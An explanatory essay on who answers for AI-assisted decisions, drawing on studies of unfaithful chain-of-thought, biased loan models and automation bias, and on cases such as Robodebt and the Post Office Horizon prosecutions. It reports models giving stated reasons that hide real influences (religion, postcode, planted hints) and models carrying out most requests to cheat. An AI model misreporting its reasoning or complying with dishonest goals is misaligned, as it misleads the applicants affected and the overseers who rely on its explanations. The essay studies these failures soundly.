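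Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests mistake incomplete explanations for false ones, since any short text leaves out most of what happened inside the model. For some models, more than half of the explanations that these tests classed as unfaithful were faithful according to other tests, and models mentioned hints far more often when they were given more room to write. The criticism of the tests is fair, but the applicant still cannot object to the use of her postcode if an explanation accurately discusses her debts and leaves the postcode out.

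Newer models still leave influences out of their reasoning, especially when those influences come from material they look up. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. The researchers asked the models questions of opinion and supplied evidence of the user's views, either in the user's message or through a tool such as an email search. When an answer followed those views, they checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it.

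All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the evidence came through a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. Telling the models to attribute everything to its source narrowed a related gap for seven models and widened it for four. These were not credit decisions, but an AI agent that gathered an applicant's records would receive nearly all its information through tools.

Planted hints are artificial, so results from tests that use them may not hold in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything, and found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful.

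### Stated reasons for loan decisions

Two studies from 2026 tested language models on lending decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 2,500 invented loan applications, in pairs that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender. They looked for differences that changed a model's decision but were missing from its stated reasons.

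In one pair of applications, the finances were identical and only a sentence about religion differed. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one on the ground that the applicant's debts were too high for their income, and approved the other on the ground that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across all the applications, it approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision differed within a pair, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

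Five of the seven models approved women slightly more often than otherwise identical men without giving gender as a reason. Two favoured applications written in a formal tone by 3 to 4 points, an effect few auditors would think to check for. The effects are small, the models date from 2025, the applications were synthetic, and the changes to them may sometimes have altered more than the researchers intended. Still, running each application twice revealed influences that reading the stated reasons would not have.

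Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, started from real American mortgage applications that lenders had refused. They made 8,373 pairs of applications with the same finances but different neighbourhoods. In each pair, one neighbourhood had a large minority population and the other was mostly white, but the two had similar incomes. They asked four small open models to approve or deny each application and to choose reasons from the nine standard codes that American lenders report.

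Three of the models refused the minority-neighbourhood version clearly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of those applications and 34.0% of the versions from white neighbourhoods. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap in its decisions. But when it refused both versions, it usually gave more reasons for refusing the minority-neighbourhood one. An audit of approval rates alone would have missed this, and the applicant from the minority neighbourhood would have had more problems to fix before reapplying.

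The list of codes partly explains what the models left out. It includes debts, credit history and collateral, but not the neighbourhood. A model that refused someone because of where they lived had no accurate code to choose, except perhaps "other". Telling the models not to discriminate made their use of "other" differ more between neighbourhoods. If a lender limits its system to a fixed list of respectable reasons, the system will give one of them whatever caused the refusal.

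### What explanations get right

The best recent evidence in favour of explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, to judge matters such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted the original model's answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation.

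They measure the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If observers predict correctly 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they gain 9 of the 30 available percentage points, or 30%. The models' own explanations delivered between 11% and 37%. These explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answers by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model's account of itself contains some information that an outsider can't supply.

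However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every observer made the wrong prediction. For the leading models the figure was roughly 7%. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

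The findings of Mayne and colleagues are compatible with those of the hint experiments, because an explanation can improve predictions on average and still leave out the one factor that a particular person would contest. A lender that ignored explanations would lose useful information about its system. But if 7% of explanations misled people in lending too, a lender that sent 1,000 unchecked explanations would mislead about 70 applicants, and it wouldn't know which ones.

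### Reading the model's internal calculations

Researchers can sometimes compare a stated reason with the calculations inside the model. Barez and colleagues describe work by Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic, who traced which internal components contributed to a single answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it combined ordinary calculation with something like a memorised table for adding numbers of about that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

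In another case the researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model's written steps appeared to lead forwards to 4, but the internal trace showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen 0.8 for an earlier step because that would produce 4. Hint experiments can show that a hint changed an answer, and the internal trace also showed how the hint changed it.

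This kind of tracing is still far from ready for a lender to use on each refusal. Lindsey and colleagues said in 2025 that it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also requires the model's weights, which a lender that rents a model over the internet doesn't have. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that ways of checking faithfulness are still tied to particular tasks, so a method that works for arithmetic may not work for credit decisions.

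Other research finds patterns across many decisions, which is easier than explaining one. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) reports that alignment, the training meant to make models behave as people want, shifted models' internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired. This finding can help an employer choose a model, but it doesn't prove that a particular disabled applicant lost a job because of that shift. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) reports that some researchers are also planting "thoughts" inside language models to learn how far the models can report on their own workings.

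### People also misreport their reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical. About 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position might have affected the choice, nearly all the shoppers denied it.

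Barez and colleagues summarise a similar early experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who showed language models a series of examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the answer in that position on new questions. The reasoning they gave justified the answer on other grounds and never mentioned its position.

In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most people didn't notice, and some justified their choice by describing features of the face they had rejected.

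These experiments support the double-standard argument's claim that human decision-makers can't reliably report what moved them either. They give a lender reason to check explanations from both its staff and a model before relying on them. They don't show that it should believe the model's explanations because it believes its staff's. When someone alleges discrimination, courts already look at records and at how the employer treated other people.

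Models are also much easier to check than people. The lender can give its model the same application a thousand times, changing only the postcode, without earlier attempts affecting the result. If this test takes little time or money, it is fair to require it for the model even though nobody could run it on a loan officer. An officer can lose their job for lying about a decision, though, which gives them a reason to be honest that the model lacks.

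### Evidence to check or testimony to accept

A lender can treat an AI system's explanation as testimony and accept it because the system produced it, or treat it as evidence and use it to work out what to test. Even specialists commonly treat explanations as testimony. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers that involved chains of thought, and found that 21.7% depended on the written reasoning being a true account of how the model worked. They recommend that researchers continue to use such reasoning for communication and monitoring, but also verify it and publish the results.

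For the loan, checking would mean turning the explanation into predictions. Suppose, as before, that the lender's letter truthfully blames the applicant's card debt but doesn't mention that her postcode counted as well. The lender can run two kinds of test:

- **Change the stated reason.** Without the debt she passes, so the debt did matter.
- **Change something the explanation leaves out.** With a different postcode she also passes, so the explanation is incomplete.

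A misleading letter would have passed the first test. The second test is harder to finish because someone has to decide what to change. Some effects appear only when two facts change together, and a model with 200 inputs has 19,900 pairs to test. A computer can still run that many tests on a small credit model. But a language model that reads an applicant's emails or covering letter has no fixed list of inputs, so the lender can test only the influences that someone thinks of.

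Even an explanation that fails a test is useful to a lender that treats it as evidence. In this example, the lender learns from the failed test that the applicant's postcode counted against her.

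## Whether responsible people catch the system's errors

A lender can learn from an incomplete explanation only if someone on its staff checks it. People who want accountability to rest on the staff expect them to check because, unlike a model, they have something to lose. Psychologists began testing that expectation in the 1990s on people flying simulated aircraft, and researchers have since tested it on people making hiring and lending decisions. Responsibility makes some people more careful, but telling someone they are responsible can change very little.

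### Reviewing and merely approving

If a lender's model recommends refusing a loan but the applicant's payslips suggest they would repay, an officer who reads the payslips and can approve the loan alone is reviewing the decision. An officer who has ten seconds per case and needs a manager's permission to disagree is just approving the model's recommendation. The lender's records would name either officer as the decision-maker, but only the one who reads the payslips would pass the UK's legal test of meaningful human involvement.

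Even an officer with time and authority may defer to the model's output when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a 1992 experiment in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist advised them to shut down the wrong engine. Although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, 75% of the pilots followed it. With a traditional checklist, only 25% made the same mistake.

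Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong form of this bias. In the weak form, a person never looks at the contrary evidence, like a loan officer who doesn't open the payslips. In the strong form, the person looks at it and follows the system's output anyway. More time might prevent the weak form, but it would do little for an officer who reads the payslips, thinks the applicant would repay, and assumes the model's prediction must be more reliable than their own judgement.

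A machine can improve people's work overall and still cause these mistakes. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored a simulated flight. Half had a computer that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and recommended what to do. It failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on 6 others. The students knew that the computer could be wrong and that their instruments were always right.

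| Average per student | With the computer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |
| Missed events, out of the 6 the computer didn't announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | Not applicable |

The students with the computer did better overall than those without it because it was usually right. But they missed far more of the events it overlooked, and they followed most of its wrong instructions. A loan officer with a good model could likewise make better decisions on average while failing to protect applicants from the model's errors, which is the officer's role.

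### What people have to answer for

In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias by holding some participants in a flight simulation accountable for different aspects of their performance. Participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were misled by fewer of the computer's mistakes. Those accountable for something narrower, such as response speed, did no better than participants who weren't held accountable.

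On this evidence, a lender that holds its loan officers accountable for how many files they clear in a day shouldn't expect that accountability to make them catch more errors.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did make fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

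A newer experiment is closer to the loan case. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose five of ten job applicants using a dashboard that rated them. In each of two rounds, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated another, and participants could find this out only by opening the applicants' details. Some participants read a warning that similar systems make errors. Others read that data protection law required them to check the ratings, that they were responsible for the choice, and that they would have to explain it afterwards.

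Participants who read the warning about errors checked more than those given only basic instructions, but participants who read about their responsibility didn't. Participants who checked more also tended to choose better applicants.

The participants were students with little at stake, and a paragraph about the GDPR is a fairly weak way to hold anyone accountable. A line in a job description may not be much stronger, though. The warning probably worked better because it gave people something to look for. An officer who knows only that they are responsible may not know what to check, but learning that credit files sometimes contain a stranger's debts gives them a reason to phone the applicant.

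It is also unclear how long any benefit lasts. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published experiments on accountability and automation, and notes that most accountability research has used short sessions with an experimenter present. Loan officers, by contrast, have to stay careful for years, usually with nobody watching.

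### Professionals who could see the bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment on people who make such decisions for a living. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. It worked like this:

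1. The researchers asked 528 members of the public to do two tasks. In one they added up numbers for five minutes, to imitate a job. In the other they received a sum of money that tripled, and decided how much of it to pay back, to imitate a loan.
2. Each professional chose between two of these people, 12 times over. They earned more if the people they chose had added well or paid back generously.
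3. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" system that used both, and favoured men and Germans.
4. The researchers told the professionals which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed, with plus and minus signs calculated by LIME, how each fact about an applicant had counted.

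Professionals using the generic system could see "Female" with minus signs next to it, but professionals relied equally on the advice of both systems. Those who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic system, professionals discriminated against women and Italians.

The professionals picked up the system's discrimination, although they often rejected its advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the advice too rarely to benefit from its accuracy, and most would have earned significantly more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to follow advice algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

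Only a few euros were at stake in the experiment. It also can't show whether the plus and minus signs helped, because every professional with a system saw them. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants gave some hints about what had gone wrong. They put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and they wanted guidance on when to overrule a system and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that organisations should stop relying on individual overseers and build checks around them, including training, rules for overruling and continuous monitoring of the results.

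Monitoring matters because a reviewer who overrules a system can add errors as well as correct them. Suppose the lender's model refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. An officer correctly approves 30 of the 50, but also approves 38 of the 950 who can't afford their loans. Wrong decisions rise from 50 to 58. The review may still be worth having, since 30 people got loans they deserved. But if the lender knows only that the officer overruled the model 68 times, it can't tell whether the officer is a good reviewer.

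### Explanations that help a reviewer check

Schmidt and colleagues argued that an officer needs the system's reasons in order to answer for a disagreement with it. Those reasons may not improve the officer's decisions, however. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in earlier experiments, explanations from tools like LIME and free-form explanations from language models can make people rely more on wrong recommendations. Explanations that point people to evidence they can check have done better.

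Worledge and colleagues built a checkable system for a court in Los Angeles. Companies that buy unpaid debts sue the debtors there. Few debtors respond, and when one doesn't, the court can rule for the company by default. Court attorneys have about four minutes to check each case file, which averages 55 pages, against more than a dozen legal requirements. In 188 cases that the court had approved, the researchers found defects that should have prevented the judgment in 4% and inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount in 10%.

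The system assesses whether a case meets each requirement and highlights the relevant lines in the original documents. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the system were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement than those without it, and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest where students would otherwise have had to search many pages. The students had more time than court staff do, so the benefit in a real court could differ.

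The method would be much better at helping the officer catch the mistaken default than an unfair postcode deduction. The system could highlight the default in the applicant's file for the officer to check, but the officer couldn't tell from the file whether the postcode deduction was fair.

Other recent experiments are less encouraging:

- *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions of the kind where human judgement is most needed. The AI had got 76 of them wrong. Seeing its two most likely answers made people more accurate on the 46 that it got right, but brought no meaningful gain on the 76.
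- *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. People missed small but important errors in a long list of the agent's steps. A new display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.
- *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) gave non-experts AI recommendations on whether to grant parole, with and without information on how biased the AI was. As the title announces, the information made their decisions fairer. A plain indication of high or low bias may be easier to act on than a row of plus and minus signs.

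More confidence without more accuracy is bad for applicants, because an officer who feels sure of a refusal will presumably be harder to persuade when they complain. In the experiment with 122 questions, people who worked on smaller parts of a question, without seeing the AI's answers, didn't show the same sign of over-reliance. This suggests that a lender might reduce over-reliance by having its officers read the payslips and write down a view before they see the score.

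### Recruiters who thought they were deciding

In experiments, a person always looks at each case, but at some employers nobody does. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the UK regulator, the ICO, talked to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment tools. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions without the safeguards the law requires for such decisions.

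Many of the employers had described their tools as decision support, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy. Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room* explains that this misunderstanding can arise when an employer assumes it is enough for a recruiter to review a shortlist at some point. Suppose 1,000 people apply, a tool picks 50, and a recruiter reads those 50 applications carefully. The recruiter can still reject someone the tool picked, but can't reinstate any of the 950 people it rejected, who are the ones who might complain.

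The regulator also warned employers to apply human involvement consistently to all candidates within a hiring stage. A recruiter who reviews only borderline candidates may help them, but everyone below the borderline still receives an automated decision.

The findings are limited because the employers volunteered, the regulator didn't audit them, and it wrote "many" instead of giving a number. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably more careful than average, so the problem may well be worse elsewhere. A&O Shearman's *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations On The Use Of Automated Decision-making* (2026) adds that many employers had either skipped the required assessment of risks to candidates' data or written one that did too little to reduce the risks.

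Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restricted solely automated decisions, while others required that officials keep their discretion or that human input be meaningful. Green concluded from the experimental evidence that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them. He also argued that the policies make it easier for a government to adopt a flawed system, because it can point to the official who is supposed to catch the flaws.

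Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its reviewers can oversee it. The public could then examine the plan and reject it. An agency could offer a trial like the one in Los Angeles as evidence. Green wrote about governments, but a lender could run the same kind of trial on its loan officers, probably for less than the cost of the model.

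### The moral crumple zone

If the officer doesn't catch the error, the lender may blame the officer. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Elish called a worker in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, the person closest to the controls takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

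One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the commentary blamed the pilots. Elish points out that they had little practice at flying by hand because of automation, and had to take over when doing so was especially difficult.

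In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at a phone, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver was at fault, but Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one and switched off the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving.

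Managers may also misjudge the people they supervise. *Judging one's own or another person's responsibility in interaction* (2022) concludes that outside observers can overestimate how much a person contributed to a result, and so blame someone who was right to trust the system. A loan officer could be blamed in this way for following a model that usually outperforms them.

It is sometimes fair to blame the reviewer. Jovchevski and colleagues think the weak form of automation bias is plausibly negligence, since the person had evidence available and didn't look at it. But they exclude errors that people make because of an unreasonable workload. An officer who has half an hour per file and ignores the payslips has done something wrong, but one who has only ten seconds hasn't had a fair chance to review the file properly.

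### Managers who control the staffing and the goal

Responsibility can rest with the senior managers who choose the system and decide how many people check it, as it does in most UK financial firms under the Senior Managers regime. In the Los Angeles court, attorneys had four minutes to check each case, but the researchers' assistants needed about 14 to do it properly. With 30,000 cases a year, closing that gap would take about 5,000 more hours of work, or roughly three more full-time staff. Whoever sets the budget can provide those hours, which no individual attorney could supply by being more conscientious.

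Managers also decide what a system is for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied how people behave when they hand a task to a machine. In their first study, 597 people saw a series of die rolls and earned more money for reporting higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it:

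| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They wrote exact rules for a machine | About 75% |
| They chose the examples that a machine learned from | About 50% |
| They set a machine's goal on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study gave almost the same figures. The less precisely people had to instruct the machine, the more they cheated, presumably because they could avoid telling it to lie. Similarly, a head of credit who asks a vendor for the most profitable model never has to write a rule that lowers people's scores for living in a poor area.

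A lender that replaces its loan officers with a model loses some people who might have objected to a bad rule. When Köbis and colleagues passed on written requests to cheat as much as possible, people carried out roughly 25% to 40% of them, depending on the task, while language models carried out about 60% to 95%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and explicit prohibitions made them carry out fewer of these requests.

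The sums were only a few cents and nobody had to defend their instructions, so these experiments don't show whether accountability would have made the participants more honest. They do suggest that a lender should require its managers to write down not just a profit target but also which facts may count against an applicant, because managers will then find it harder to claim ignorance later.

Responsibility shouldn't rest with managers alone. The head of credit doesn't read payslips, and the 2000 experiment suggests that people check more carefully when they answer for the accuracy of their own decisions. An officer with enough time and authority can fairly answer for how well they reviewed a file. The manager should answer for the model and for whether the officer had that time and authority.

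### Utah loosens the review in stages

A pilot in Utah shows how these responsibilities can shift while the AI system stays the same. On 5 October 2026 the state began letting a system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. How closely a physician reviews its work depends on how many patients have been treated so far. The last column below is a judgement about who could fairly answer for a bad prescription, not a statement of Utah law.

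| Patients | What the physician does | Who could fairly answer for a bad prescription |
|---|---|---|
| The first 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it | The physician for approving it, and the company for recommending it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions after the fact | The company for issuing it, and the physician only for failing to notice it afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | The company, and the state for letting it prescribe on these terms |

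In the pilot's last stage, the physician checks only a sample of prescriptions, so a particular one may never be seen by anyone. Suppose the system issues 200 prescriptions a week, two of them are wrong, and the physician checks 20. The sample has about a 19% chance of including at least one of the wrong ones, so the physician would typically need about five weeks to find one. By then about ten patients would have had the wrong treatment. It would be unreasonable to blame the physician for that, because the pilot's designers chose to check only a sample.

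Acne creams are a sensible place to try this, since most mistakes will do little harm. The early stages also provide evidence for deciding whether to relax supervision in the later ones, but less than it might seem. If 3% of prescriptions were wrong, the first 100 would still have about a 5% chance of containing no errors. If the physician missed half of the errors, there would be the same chance of finding none at an error rate of 6%. A physician with automation bias would approve nearly everything, which would make the system look ready for less supervision.

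The company could test whether the physician catches errors by adding some deliberately wrong recommendations to the first stage and stopping any the physician approved before they reached a patient. Kupfer and colleagues did much the same with their dashboard. A lender could test its loan officers with invented applications, some of which wrongly include another person's default, before it tells applicants that an officer makes the final decision.

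## What happened when people challenged automated decisions

When a reviewer misses a mistaken refusal, the applicant has to challenge it herself. People have been challenging the results of computer systems for more than twenty years. They could usually tell which organisation was using the system, but how much they could find out about the system itself varied widely. Some could prove their case with a screenshot or simple arithmetic, but others went to prison while a software company held records that might have cleared them.

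### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The site's chatbot replied that customers could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and claimed within a week. Air Canada refused because its actual policy, which was on a page the chatbot had linked to, ruled out retroactive claims.

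Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and decided the case as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, which covered interest, fees and the difference between the two fares.

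Air Canada gave Rivers no information about what kind of system the chatbot was. He didn't need any, because Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer and anyone could compare it with the policy. Rivers had to decide whether the airline had taken reasonable care to keep its website accurate, and it plainly hadn't.

The airline also lost a smaller point because it denied Moffatt's allegations but produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. Rivers assumed that any such evidence would have hurt the airline's case, and accepted the figure of C$380 each way that an employee had given Moffatt by phone. Courts could make the same assumption about a lender that won't disclose how it scored an applicant, which would give lenders a good reason to find out how their systems score applicants. But this would be much less help to an applicant who only suspects that something is wrong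 with her score, because Moffatt had a specific figure for the airline to contradict.

The case is also an easy one because the chatbot gave wrong information but didn't decide anything, and employees handled the refund claim. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, though few judges seem likely to accept the airline's argument.

### Robodebt's averaging rule

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019 the government ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover money from people who seemed to have under-reported their earnings. The tax office had only annual figures, so the scheme often spread them evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the average as what the person had actually earned in each.

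This works for someone with a steady wage. Suppose instead that a woman has no job for the first half of the year and earns $2,000 a fortnight in the second half. She claims benefit only while she is out of work. To keep the sums simple, the benefit is $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
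| What she earned | Nothing | $2,000 |
| What averaging assumed she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $600 | Nothing |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | $150 | Not claimed |
| Apparent overpayment | $450 | None |

Over the first 13 fortnights the apparent debt comes to $5,850. She really owes nothing.

The department first wrote to people asking them to confirm or correct the figures. Some never saw the letters, and others no longer had payslips from years earlier. If people couldn't disprove the average, the department demanded the money.

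People could see the mistake without the source code. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, but it kept using the method. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same problem couldn't learn that someone had won.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had calculated in this way for Deanna Amato was invalid. It later refunded about A$750 million, cancelled other debts and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

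In July 2023 a Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It traced the decisions to named people. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation. Early in 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, that the scheme would need a change in the law, but the cabinet approved it without being told this. The Commission found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected. In 2024 the Public Service Commissioner found that 12 officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times, but couldn't penalise those who had already left.

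Robodebt is good evidence that people can establish who was responsible for an automated scheme without any explanation from the software. They only needed to know the averaging rule, because the software had no other basis for its decisions. But establishing responsibility didn't bring quick redress, and the scheme continued for more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling. Many people also paid because they didn't understand where the debt had come from. A letter that set out the calculation, as the table does, would have helped them much more than knowing which minister was responsible.

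### The Post Office's Horizon prosecutions

Subpostmasters run local branches for the UK's Post Office, and their contracts made them cover certain losses. From 1999 the branches used Horizon, an accounting system from the company now called Fujitsu. When Horizon showed that a branch had less money than it should have, the Post Office often treated the shortfall as theft and brought its own prosecution against the subpostmaster.

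The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 based on evidence from Horizon. One of them was Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey. Before her trial in 2010, her lawyers asked repeatedly for more data about the system and got only some of it. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

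Everybody knew that the Post Office ran the branches and had chosen Horizon, but this didn't help the subpostmasters, because they were the ones on trial. In Bovens's terms, the courts made the subpostmasters explain the missing money when they should have questioned the Post Office.

The law of evidence made this worse. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out how it changed. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a prosecutor who relied on a computer's record had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing this section, and Parliament did so in 1999. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

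A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have malfunctioned, and the prosecution must then prove that it worked. But a subpostmaster could see only that Horizon's total differed from the cash in the till, which theft could also explain. The better evidence was in Fujitsu's log of known errors, and to get it, a defendant had to persuade a court that there was probably a fault.

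The Post Office disclosed the log only after 555 subpostmasters brought a civil case, and it resisted at first. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls. He compared the Post Office's faith in the system to "maintaining that the earth is flat". The subpostmasters had just settled for £57.75 million, but most of it went on legal costs. Courts began to quash convictions, and in May 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute.

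Horizon ran exactly as it was coded, and engineers could diagnose its faults, so people could explain the system. The subpostmasters lacked records that other people already had, which makes Horizon stronger evidence for reviewability than for explainable models.

### Reform of the presumption

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption from January to April 2025. It proposed that any reform should cover evidence generated by software, including AI, and gave accounting programs and fraud detection software as examples. The reform would not cover evidence that a device merely records, such as a text message or a photograph. The Ministry also wanted to exclude breathalyser readings, although a breathalyser calculates its result too.

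In February 2026, peers tried to change the law. An amendment recorded in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) would have abolished the presumption in criminal cases and required prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable. The legal charity JUSTICE supported this kind of requirement in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), partly because AI and deepfakes are starting to reach the courts.

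Peers debated a redrafted version on 10 March. According to Hansard, Baroness Hamwee recalled wondering how people would feel if a court convicted them on evidence that "could not be explained", and added that the subpostmasters had since answered that question. Another peer said that Baroness Levitt, the minister responsible, seemed determined to solve the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, according to the parliamentary debate service Westminster Brief.

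The minister had also sent peers comparisons with other countries. In France, a party must show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered. In Germany, a system must meet formal test protocols before a court relies on its output. India has a strict statutory process for authenticating digital evidence. The peer who read these out observed that criminal justice still functions in those countries.

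Baroness Chakrabarti, who had proposed the amendment, withdrew it and said the details of the new rules and the guidance for prosecutors would matter. The Bill became the Victims and Courts Act 2026, and UK Parliament dates the Act's text to May. Without the amendment, the Act did not change the presumption, which still appears to apply.

New procedural rules could help a good deal if they required prosecutors to disclose fault records early. One peer asked how someone could contest a glitch without proper access to the system that produced it. Rules that don't answer that question would leave the next defendant in much the same position as Seema Misra.

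### Houston's secret teacher scores

The school district in Houston, Texas, used a statistical model called EVAAS to rate its teachers. The model estimated how much a teacher's pupils had improved on tests compared with similar pupils across the state. The district could dismiss a teacher for a poor rating. SAS, the company that owned the model, kept its code and formulas secret.

The teachers' union and several teachers sued. The district conceded that teachers couldn't reproduce their own scores from the information they had. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them either, despite having far better access to the code than any teacher would get.

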